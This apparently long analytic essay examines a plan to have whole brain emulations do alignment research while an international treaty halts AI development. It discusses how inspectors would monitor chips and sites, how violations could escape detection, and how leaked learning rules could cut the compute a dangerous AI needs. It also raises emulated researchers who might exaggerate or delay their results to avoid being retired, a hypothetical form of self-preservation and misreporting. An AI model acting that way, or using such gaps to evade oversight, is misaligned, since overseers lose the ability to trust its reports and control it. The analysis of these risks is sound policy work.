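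The draft's rules for monitored training fit emulations even worse. If a regulator treated an emulation's learning as training, the operator would have to give inspectors access to all the data the emulation learned from and provide copies of the emulation on request. The learning method would also have to be on an official list of approved techniques. Approving the brain's learning rules for emulations would also approve them for neuromorphic AI, unless the list excluded that use.

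Inspecting what goes into the building would be simpler. An emulation starts from one scan and then takes in roughly as much information as a person does through the senses, whereas a large AI model learns from an enormous collection of text and images. Inspectors who controlled the site's outside connections could watch for data on that scale without reading anyone's thoughts. Governments could also forbid operators to run emulations and AI models in the same building. The 1991 START I treaty similarly barred the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites, so that monitors didn't have to tell missiles from space rockets.

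### Checking the people who do the research

Adding emulation scientists to the draft's interviews would be easy at first, since fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The draft also recommends resident auditors where permitted work is hard to distinguish from restricted research, and the emulation project would qualify. Auditors would need to know neuroscience as well as machine learning, because the most dangerous discovery might look like an ordinary result about synapses.

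Once emulated researchers exist, employment records become less useful to inspectors, because the operator can add a skilled AI researcher by starting another copy instead of hiring someone. A monthly interview with an emulation running at five times human speed would have to cover five months of its work. Inspectors would have to count the running copies and control what leaves the site instead of relying on interviews.

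Even for ordinary AI, the draft is weakest at verifying that existing models aren't doing dangerous research. Scher and colleagues think this is much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new model. They accept the weakness because they doubt that the models of August 2025 could contribute much to building superintelligence, but the emulated researchers would be chosen for their ability to do so.

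### How knowledge could reach AI developers

Inspecting chips does not stop ideas from spreading. The essay on partial emulations warns that AI developers would find uses for pieces of a brain long before anyone copied a whole one, and it names Flourish as a company likely to want them. Flourish, which has $500 million in funding according to the essay, employs a neuroscientist who hopes to help discover the brain's core algorithm.

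Machine learning could make the leak worse. If researchers use it to fill gaps in their understanding of the brain, the resulting emulation may work better without being more human. The project would then have shown AI developers how to turn an incomplete copy of a brain into a more capable machine, which they could keep improving without caring whether it still resembled any person.

Nick Bostrom raised this danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes on the book, he thought it fairly likely that AI would arrive before whole brain emulation even if emulation progressed quickly, because developers could build neuromorphic AI from partial emulations.

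A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of the same book, suggests a reason to expect less leakage. Most technologies improve gradually, but emulation copies a finished design. The commenter compares it to picking the lock on a vault that holds an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology. Better lock-picking tools yield no nanotechnology until the door opens, and then a great deal at once.

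The comparison works well for scanning, because a partial wiring diagram can't think and faster microscopes are of little use to an AI company. It works badly for functionalization, because one good rule for how synapses learn might be useful without the rest of the brain. In the schedule above, functionalization comes first, and mouse validation and the human scan take another four to eight months, during which the learning rules are known but no person has been emulated. Scanning the human brain first would shorten this gap, but researchers would have to destroy a brain before they knew which molecules to record.

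### The estimate that the leak is worth a day

The forum memo's estimate that a $100 million emulation programme would speed up AI by about a day comes from multiplying two fractions for each year of AI development:

Acceleration = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (the programme's share of relevant neuroscience) × 1 year

The memo uses 3% for the first fraction and 7% for the second, which gives 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days. Its low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. The 7% comes from comparing $100 million with the $1 to $2 billion the world spends each year on research into how the brain computes. The 3% is a judgement about history. By a generous count, neuroscience contributed a fifth of the major ideas in deep learning since the field began, but only about 5% of those from the past 15 years and almost none from the last five.

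The essay on partial emulations doesn't dispute the history, but explains it by arguing that neuroscience has not yet progressed far enough to offer AI developers much. On this view, past transfers are weak evidence about a project that comes close to emulating a person, because such a project would require discoveries that no earlier one made.

Both can be right, because the memo estimates the average effect of a modest programme that will probably not get very far, while the essay considers one that nearly succeeds. A donor deciding whether to fund better microscopes should therefore give more weight to the memo, and a government exempting a project whose team expects to finish within a year or two should give more weight to the essay.

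Days of acceleration are also the wrong measure once a ban is in force, because the ban relies on dangerous AI needing many chips, and a better learning method reduces the number needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about two to give the same protection.

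If a learning rule taken from the brain made training a hundred times more efficient, the limit would have to fall to about a sixth of an H100. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so governments would have to monitor ordinary households. No one knows whether the brain contains such a rule, but Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests much more efficient methods exist.

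### Bostrom's case for and against emulation first

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) sets out Bostrom's reasoning and disputes part of it. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI more dangerous than either brain emulation or AI designed from scratch. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen values. It would also lack the compassion and other human values of an emulated person. An AI that resembles the brain a little may therefore be less safe than one that doesn't resemble it at all, and safety improves again only when the resemblance is nearly complete.

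The argument for promoting emulation is that it might produce safer minds. Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. One emulation with bad intentions would be much less dangerous than a hostile superintelligence, since the world already contains billions of human-level minds and none has taken over.

Eth also expects small copying errors to be tolerable because the brain is resilient. The brain does tolerate some kinds of damage, as patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The argument is less convincing for errors in the learning rules, because even small chemical changes can alter memory and emotion.

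Bostrom's two main arguments against promoting emulation are that it spills over into neuromorphic AI and that it would leave a second dangerous transition still to come. De novo AI doesn't have to follow the brain's design, so it will eventually become more powerful than any emulation, and somebody will eventually build it. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of de novo superintelligence. If de novo superintelligence comes first and goes well, people can use its help to develop emulation afterwards, so they face only one great danger.

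Eth accepts that the second transition would be more dangerous, but argues that emulated researchers would make it safer. They could think faster than other people, and their backers could choose them for intelligence and good character. They could also supply much more of the human feedback that some methods use to teach an AI values. If such a team couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary researchers would be even less likely to.

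Much of this depends on how fast emulations think. Eth relies on the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that they might typically think about 1,000 times as fast as people. At five times human speed, their advantage would be much smaller. Commercial competition could also weaken the argument, because employers might select emulations for profit instead of character. Eth supports work on emulation only if it speeds up emulation considerably more than neuromorphic AI. He favours tiny probes that record activity inside living neurons, since emulation needs that detail more than neuromorphic AI does.

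### How the case changes when a superintelligence comes first

Bostrom and Eth compare worlds in which people develop emulation before superintelligence. In the plan considered here, a limited de novo superintelligence already exists and develops the emulation itself.

This makes the spillover easier to contain, although thieves could still take the brain's learning rules from the finished emulator. The stolen rules become more valuable as the ban on ordinary AI becomes more effective, because rivals who have lost their large clusters could use a method that needs far fewer chips. Rivals who are still free to develop de novo AI may gain little from them.

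The argument about a second transition gets stronger. Bostrom's preferred order has one great danger because the first superintelligence, if it goes well, can protect people from later ones. In the emulation plan, the first superintelligence does one job and then steps aside. People have to survive its construction, then a period with emulations and a ban, and finally the arrival of an AI with a wider remit. The chance of getting through all three is:

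P(success) = P(the limited AI is safe) × P(the ban and the emulations hold) × P(the final AI is safe)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that building an open-ended superintelligence immediately would go well 30% of the time, that the limited AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and that the period with emulations has a 90% chance of passing without disaster. The plan then has a 72% chance of reaching the last step. It beats the immediate attempt only if the emulated researchers raise the chance that the final AI is safe from 30% to more than about 42%. That seems achievable if they gain centuries of thought, but much less certain if they gain ten years.

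### The comparison with civilian nuclear power

Nuclear power is the nearest precedent for permitting one use of a dangerous technology while forbidding another. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, just as the chips that run an emulation could train an AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, countries without nuclear weapons may run reactors if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

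An emulation exemption would be easier to police than nuclear power in one respect, because the plan needs only a few emulation sites, perhaps one, while dozens of countries want nuclear power. Governments could afford to fill a single site with inspectors from every interested country.

Checking what happens inside a data center would be harder. Nuclear inspectors can detect diverted uranium by weighing and counting what remains. But a chip that has spent 35 hours on forbidden training is still in its rack and looks the same as before, so an inventory would not detect the violation. Inspectors would have to continuously monitor what the chips do for as long as the site operates.

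Emulation research might reduce the number of chips that a dangerous AI needs, which would weaken the ban even in countries that have no emulation site. Running a reactor, by contrast, trains nuclear engineers but doesn't reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. The United States has treated dangerous nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private work. Governments could treat knowledge of the brain's learning rules the same way, but this would make some results secret for neuroscientists who study memory disorders.

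Two nuclear cases suggest that cheating would occur away from the monitored emulation site. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned of undeclared enrichment in Iran and undeclared plutonium in North Korea with the help of intelligence from other governments. Breaking the rules at a closely watched site would be difficult. The greater risk is that its staff and discoveries would help a project elsewhere, so the draft's interviews and whistleblower protections matter as much as the cameras.

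Finally, a country can leave the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea withdrew from it and later tested a nuclear bomb. The draft agreement requires twelve months' notice, during which the coalition can make sure that the departing country doesn't keep the means to build a superintelligence. For a country with an emulation site, that would mean removing the chips. This would stop the emulated people running there, whereas closing a reactor only means losing some electricity. Governments would hesitate to do it, and a country that wanted to keep its chips could rely on that hesitation.

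## Governing the emulated people and ending the ban

The plan leaves a small group of emulated researchers to work out how to build an AI that could decide humanity's future. Governments would need good reasons to trust these researchers, rules for treating them decently, and a way to tell when their work was finished.

### Whether emulations can be trusted with the task

An emulation starts with human values, whereas developers have to put values into a de novo AI. If the copy is accurate, a researcher who was honest and careful when scanned will still be honest and careful when the emulation starts. People also have long experience of judging one another's characters.

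Testers could examine an emulation far more thoroughly than they could a living person. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch the software directly. All copies of the same saved state begin with the same motives, so what testers learn about one initially applies to the others.

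All of this depends on the copy being accurate. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder thinks it quite possible that errors in the learning rules would leave an uploaded person "effectively drunk or insane". An emulation that seemed drunk would alarm everybody, but a slight loss of caution would be more dangerous because it might take years to show.

Isolation could change even a perfect copy. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed has to slow down to talk to anyone outside. If it does so for one hour of each subjective day, the other 23 hours pass in about eight seconds, and its average speed falls to 24 times human speed. It can't have both ordinary friendships with people outside and centuries of extra time. At five times human speed, the same daily hour only reduces the average to about 4.3.

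Nobody has spent a century with the same fifty colleagues, though the researchers would have one another for company and humans lived in small bands for most of their history. In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, an emulation built from many brains, her performance drops sharply if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. They cite Robin Hanson for the idea that an emulated mind ages even when its hardware doesn't. No one has any data on this, but a century of research would take the emulations well past any normal human lifespan.

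Power could also corrupt a perfect copy. Thirty years of good behavior while answering to employers, colleagues and courts is weak evidence of how someone would behave as one of the only people who knew how to build a superintelligence. Testers could stage an opportunity to seize power, but the emulation might behave well because it knew the opportunity could be staged. The safest response is to limit what the emulated researchers can do. They could design an AI and explain the design, but other people would control the machines needed to build it.

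### What copying does to a group

Shulman argues that copying could produce "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Suppose a company saves a copy of an emulation when she is rested and alert. Whenever a short job arrives, the company runs a new copy from that saved state, deletes it when the job is done, and uses the computer for the next one. This gives the company a rested, alert worker for every job, as long as the copies accept deletion.

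Some people might accept deletion. In a survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might see deletion as a soldier sees death in battle, especially if another copy would carry on their projects.

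Regular resets also keep a group loyal, since no copy runs long enough to change its mind. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of a few trusted people, and assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman thinks such a group could enforce a liberal constitution or an arms treaty, but could also impose a permanent totalitarian state. The group might also accept terrible losses in a war. Ordinary citizens have a strong reason not to attack if retaliation would kill 90% of their country's people, but a superorganism could treat the same losses as routine deletions and replace its members afterwards.

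Resets are less useful for research because they erase what the researcher has learned. Suppose each copy works for a year and leaves notes for a fresh copy, which needs a month to absorb each earlier year of work. The thirteenth copy would spend its whole year reading. Better summaries would help, but a researcher who has to work on an idea for decades could change over that time. The plan therefore can't rely on resets, even though they would keep its researchers most predictable.

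### What editing does to values

Engineers might also try to make emulations more intelligent. Since nobody understands the brain well enough to design an improvement, the easiest method might be artificial evolution. They would make many copies, change each one slightly, keep those that scored best on intelligence tests, and repeat.

The tests would select for intelligence but not for values, so values would drift. For example, if each round preserved 99% of a person's values, about 90% would remain after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. The result might be a superintelligence with partly human values, which could produce a future better than extinction but far worse than people hoped for. It might also produce a future worse than extinction, because human brains already have a capacity for malice.

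Most random changes to a brain do harm, so this process would create many damaged people. Volunteers would have to accept an experimental scan that destroys the brain, and then accept having these changes made to copies of themselves. Both requirements favour people who tolerate risk, even though the job calls for caution.

Engineers could reduce the drift by leaving long gaps between rounds of improvement, so that each generation had time to work out how to make the next change more safely. They could also stop after a modest improvement and have the slightly cleverer emulations study alignment. Either approach works only if everyone who can edit emulations shows the same restraint. A company that skipped the gaps would get ahead, so emulation looks safer under strict regulation or a single organisation's control than on an open market.

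Shulman expects competition between countries to undermine regulation by any one of them. If emulations made an economy double every few weeks, a country that permitted risky experiments could soon overpower one that didn't. But that assumes emulations are cheap. At $8,000 or more per hour of emulated thought, governments would probably have years to agree on common rules before the commercial pressure became that strong.

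### A monopoly and fair access

A monopoly would exclude people with a strong claim to the technology. Someone dying of cancer might see a scan as their only chance of survival, and other countries would object if only one government's citizens could think at five times human speed. A monopoly would also add to the first developer's existing power by giving it control of the technology that Shulman thinks could support permanent totalitarian rule.

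At first, the shortage of equipment would limit scanning more than the rules would, since even 96,000 microscopes could scan only six people a year. As scanning became cheaper, governments could separate access to a scan from permission to copy or edit the result. The drift argument applies mainly to editing, and the superorganism argument mainly to copying. Neither gives much reason to stop a dying person from being scanned and stored, or from later running as a single unedited emulation.

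This compromise would still leave someone in charge of the stored people. An international body with members from rival countries would be a safer custodian than the developer, because each member would have a reason to watch the others.

### Choosing the first people

In *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy study how institutions chose astronauts, judges and the donors for the Human Genome Project, looking for a way to choose the first person to upload. They expect any emulation to become superintelligent, so they compare the choice to deciding what sort of god to have. They want humanity to make the choice together, but they reject a popular election.

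Their ideal candidate is a competent researcher who has long been content with life and cares about the welfare of all people, but has little interest in power or tradition. Everyone must volunteer and give informed consent. They propose an age range of 21 to 65, with the upper limit taken from the rules for airline pilots. They also want a training period, as astronauts had, so that the project gets to know the candidates and anyone with doubts can withdraw before it is too late.

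Some of these criteria suit the emulation plan badly. Feygin and colleagues favour someone passive and averse to conflict, which makes sense if the main fear is an aggressive emulation. But the emulated researchers may have to tell impatient governments that a design isn't safe. In Thomas Cederborg's scenario about the "last judge", a mind too anxious to object lets a fatal flaw through. A better candidate would have little interest in power but would keep objecting when they saw a mistake.

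They would also exclude anyone involved in the research, along with their relatives. The genome project barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA because they might have felt pressured to take part. An alignment researcher employed by the developer would face more pressure, because a colleague's survival would depend on the scan. Yet a strict version of the rule could exclude many of the people who know most about the problem. The emulation project could reduce the conflict by having outsiders recruit the volunteers and by barring employers from scanning their own staff.

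The selectors could probably choose only a handful of people to emulate. Because copies share their original's blind spots, choosing several people who disagree with one another would be worth a slower start.

### Consent to a scan that destroys the brain

Feygin and colleagues assume that the original person and the emulation will lead separate lives. But in the emulation plan, the scan destroys the brain, so the volunteer agrees either to an unusual kind of survival or to death.

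No doctor could tell the volunteer whether the emulation would be the same person. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) accepts that personal identity may be only psychological continuity, in which case a good emulation might be the same person. But he doesn't rule out later discoveries that would change people's minds. Before anyone knew about DNA, a community might reasonably have said that the man who acted as a child's father was the father. Genetics then added a fact that many people consider important. A future theory of consciousness might similarly persuade people that an emulation isn't the person who was scanned.

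Volunteers can consent to a risk that nobody can measure, but the law would have to permit a procedure that may count as killing them. The project could avoid part of this problem by scanning people who had arranged to have their brains preserved after death. That would limit which researchers it could copy, and damage from illness or poor preservation could make the copies less accurate.

### Making a mind safe and treating it well

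Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company that makes Emma plausibly wrongs her while trying to make her safe. The table applies their list to a copied volunteer.

| Possible wrong | How it could happen under the plan | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The project makes a person in order to use her | Consent before the scan, and few copies |
| Destruction | Engineers delete faulty or unneeded copies | Storing them instead |
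| Suffering | A bad scan causes distress or confusion | Stopping the run early |
| Deception | Testers stage false opportunities to escape | Agreeing to such tests in advance |
| Brainwashing | A "repair" also changes her opinions | Outside review of every edit |
| Surveillance | Inspectors read her memories | Strict limits on what they may read |
| Exploitation | She has only one possible employer | Pay, and a right to stop working |
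| Confinement | She can't leave the sealed site | Somewhere else to live afterwards |
| Stunting | The ban forbids her to enhance herself | A review when the ban ends |
| Disenfranchisement | She has no say in the rules that govern her | Voting rights, and a representative |

Bradley and Saad don't think consent can justify what Emma's makers do. She can't agree to the process that shapes her before she exists, and she can't give informed consent while the company deceives her. They also want especially strong evidence of consent when a serious harm mainly benefits others, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

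A copied volunteer avoids the first difficulty, because she existed before the scan and could discuss the tests with a lawyer. She could agree to let testers deceive her at times she wouldn't know in advance. But after ten years inside the computer, she might reject what she signed, and ten copies of her might disagree about it. A fair contract would let each copy stop working, even though that copy would know too much about dangerous AI to move freely into the outside world.

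The developer could argue that mistreating a few emulations is a lesser evil than human extinction. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of this kind of reasoning, because people have committed many atrocities against outsiders for the good of their own group. They also note that companies together create the race they fear if each one mistreats its emulations out of fear of less ethical rivals.

The argument is stronger for the emulation plan than for Emma's makers, because the plan needs far fewer emulated lives. Fifty researchers working for a century would live 5,000 subjective years, whereas Emma's copies live about ten billion in the final stage of testing alone. But the small numbers don't excuse avoidable cruelty, and they make it practical to treat each person well.

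The developer would still face this problem if it doubted that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give Emma at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests are at least comparable to an ordinary human's. Even a 1% chance that a procedure tortures someone would normally be enough to stop it.

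Some of the harm would come before anyone emulated a human. Bradley and Saad, citing Anders Sandberg's work on the ethics of brain emulation, raise the concern that research may require painful experiments on living animals. This concern applies to the mouse tests in djbinder's schedule, and would apply to tests on monkeys. If an emulated human can suffer, an emulated mouse might too.

### Pausing, resetting and deleting

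An emulation loses very little if it is paused for an hour, but during a twenty-year pause it could lose every friend it had outside. A reset erases whatever it has experienced since the last saved state, and deletion without a backup destroys the emulation entirely.

Shulman describes a view of personal identity on which deleting a copy and replacing it with one saved the night before may be no worse than forgetting an evening. Bradley and Saad regard routinely deleting copies as destroying many distinct people. They don't think backups solve the problem, because someone still has to decide when to make them and what eventually happens to them.

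The two views disagree less about a copy that has run for ten minutes than about one that has worked for twenty years. The law could therefore give a copy more protection as it gains experience that no other copy shares. Engineers could stop a faulty first run at once and keep its state in storage, but would need a court's permission to erase a researcher who had been running for months.

The right to keep running would be expensive, because the chips for one emulation cost about $350 million a year at djbinder's central estimate. Fifty retired researchers would cost as much as fifty working ones, so governments would be tempted to put them all in storage once their work was done. The project should set aside money for retirement before it scans anyone. It could also run retired emulations for one day in every hundred, which would reduce the cost of each to about $3.5 million a year, but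 everyone else would live through a hundred days for each one of theirs.

### Whether inspectors may read a mind

Inspectors have good reasons to look inside an emulation, since they might find an illegal edit or a plan to escape. But they could also read its private memories and political opinions, which no police force can do to an ordinary suspect. If the emulations knew that inspectors could read everything, they might avoid the unpopular ideas that research sometimes needs.

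A reasonable rule would let inspectors check the software and the record of edits, but require a warrant from an independent court before they examine anyone's thoughts. The volunteers would agree to this before the scan.

Even a routine check raises a moral question if inspectors rerun part of an emulation's day. Kent asks whether living exactly the same life *N* times is worth *N* times as much as living it once, or whether only one life has been lived. The same question applies to a single second. If each repetition counts, rerunning a second of grief creates another second of grief. Inspectors could avoid the issue by choosing uneventful moments to check.

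Shulman suggests another use for emulations, which is to carry out inspections without leaking secrets. Rival governments could send joint teams of emulated inspectors, who would watch one another and send out only short, public messages. Afterwards, the teams would return to an earlier saved state, so they would remember nothing that could help anyone plan an attack. This could also protect an emulated researcher's privacy, but the inspectors would have to accept losing their memories of each visit.

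### How copies would count in a vote

If every running copy had a vote, anyone with enough chips could create voters. Hardware would limit this at first. All the AI chips that forecasters expect to exist by the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 emulations, too few to decide most national elections. But that many emulations could easily take over a small council, including one set up to govern the emulation project.

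A person and their copy can deserve equal care even if it is unsafe to let people double their influence by copying themselves, so Kent's question about the value of identical lives doesn't settle the matter. The law could divide one vote equally among everyone descended from the same scan, so that a thousand copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. This would stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves, but it would be unfair to copies that had lived apart for decades and come to hold very different views. Governments could let long-separated copies apply for full votes, provided that an independent body had approved the copying beforehand.

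Speed creates another imbalance, because an emulation running at five times human speed lives through twenty subjective years between elections held every four years. Emulations might reasonably want a local government inside the site, with more frequent elections, while still voting in national elections on the usual schedule.

### Who decides that alignment is solved

The emulated researchers would understand their solution better than anyone else, but they shouldn't have the final say on whether it works. They would have a reason never to finish if they expected to be switched off when the project ends, and a reason to finish too soon if success were their only way out of the computer. Guaranteeing them the same retirement whatever they conclude would weaken both incentives.

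Their agreement might also mean very little, since even a unanimous vote by a thousand copies of one person could amount to one person's opinion. Suppose a good reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If five such reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000, but if they are fresh copies of one person reading the same document, the chance stays close to 20%.

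A second team of emulations, scanned from different people and kept apart from the first, could search for mistakes at the same speed. Human experts would then have to check the result, which is much harder if the emulations have done a century of work in four days. The experts would need time to read the work, test the design on weaker systems and ask for changes. In a fast project, checking could therefore take more calendar time than research, and the ban would have to last through both.

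Experts can judge whether the AI is likely to do what its designers intend, but they have no special authority to decide what its purpose should be. Governments, and the people they represent, would have to make that decision.

### When to lift the ban

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would end the halt only when AI development can proceed safely. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. They also want time to deal with concentration of power, misuse of AI and mass unemployment, which could all remain problems after researchers had solved alignment.

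Some people who replied to the draft were sympathetic to a different end point, with the halt lasting until there are uploads or humans with enhanced intelligence. Inspectors could recognise this milestone more easily than "safe", because they could meet the uploads. But the uploads would only be starting the research at that point, so a ban that ended as soon as they existed would release every rival before the research had made progress.

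A workable treaty could combine the two conditions. The arrival of emulations would trigger a review of the ban, and the restrictions would stay until outside experts had checked a solution and governments had approved its use. The MIRI draft requires both the United States and China to agree, which would protect against a hasty decision but also let either government block a sound one, perhaps because it dislikes who would control the new AI.

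Other critics of the draft doubt that any halt would last that long. One reported that such agreements often broke down in war games. These critics would rather keep developing AI for as long as people can control it, and use the stronger systems to speed up alignment research. They point out that researchers need computing power and capable AI to experiment on, as well as more time. A defender of the draft replied that researchers could ask the international body for the computing power to run large experiments. The emulated researchers would probably have to do the same, since some of their ideas would need testing on real AI systems.

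### If the researchers never succeed

If the emulated researchers made no progress, governments could scan new people with different ideas, or restore some of the original researchers from earlier saved states to try another approach. They could also carefully enhance the researchers, accepting some risk that their values would drift. Eventually governments would have to choose between waiting longer and building an AI that might not be safe.

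A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the researchers find a solution, and *h* the yearly chance that the halt collapses. If both stay constant:

P(solution before collapse) ≈ *q* / (*q* + *h*)

Suppose the future goes well 90% of the time after a solution, 10% of the time after a collapse, and 30% of the time if governments launch the best available design now. If *q* and *h* are both 5%, waiting gives a 50% chance of a good future, which is clearly better than launching now. If years of failure suggest that *q* is only 1%, waiting gives about 23%, and launching now is better. These numbers are invented, but they show that waiting can become the riskier choice when the halt is fragile and the research has stalled.

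Impatient governments would have a motive to underestimate *q*, while emulations that feared retirement might exaggerate it. A treaty could reduce the temptation by setting review dates before the work began and asking several independent groups for their estimates. It should also specify what happens when the groups disagree, because a longer dispute gives the halt more time to collapse.
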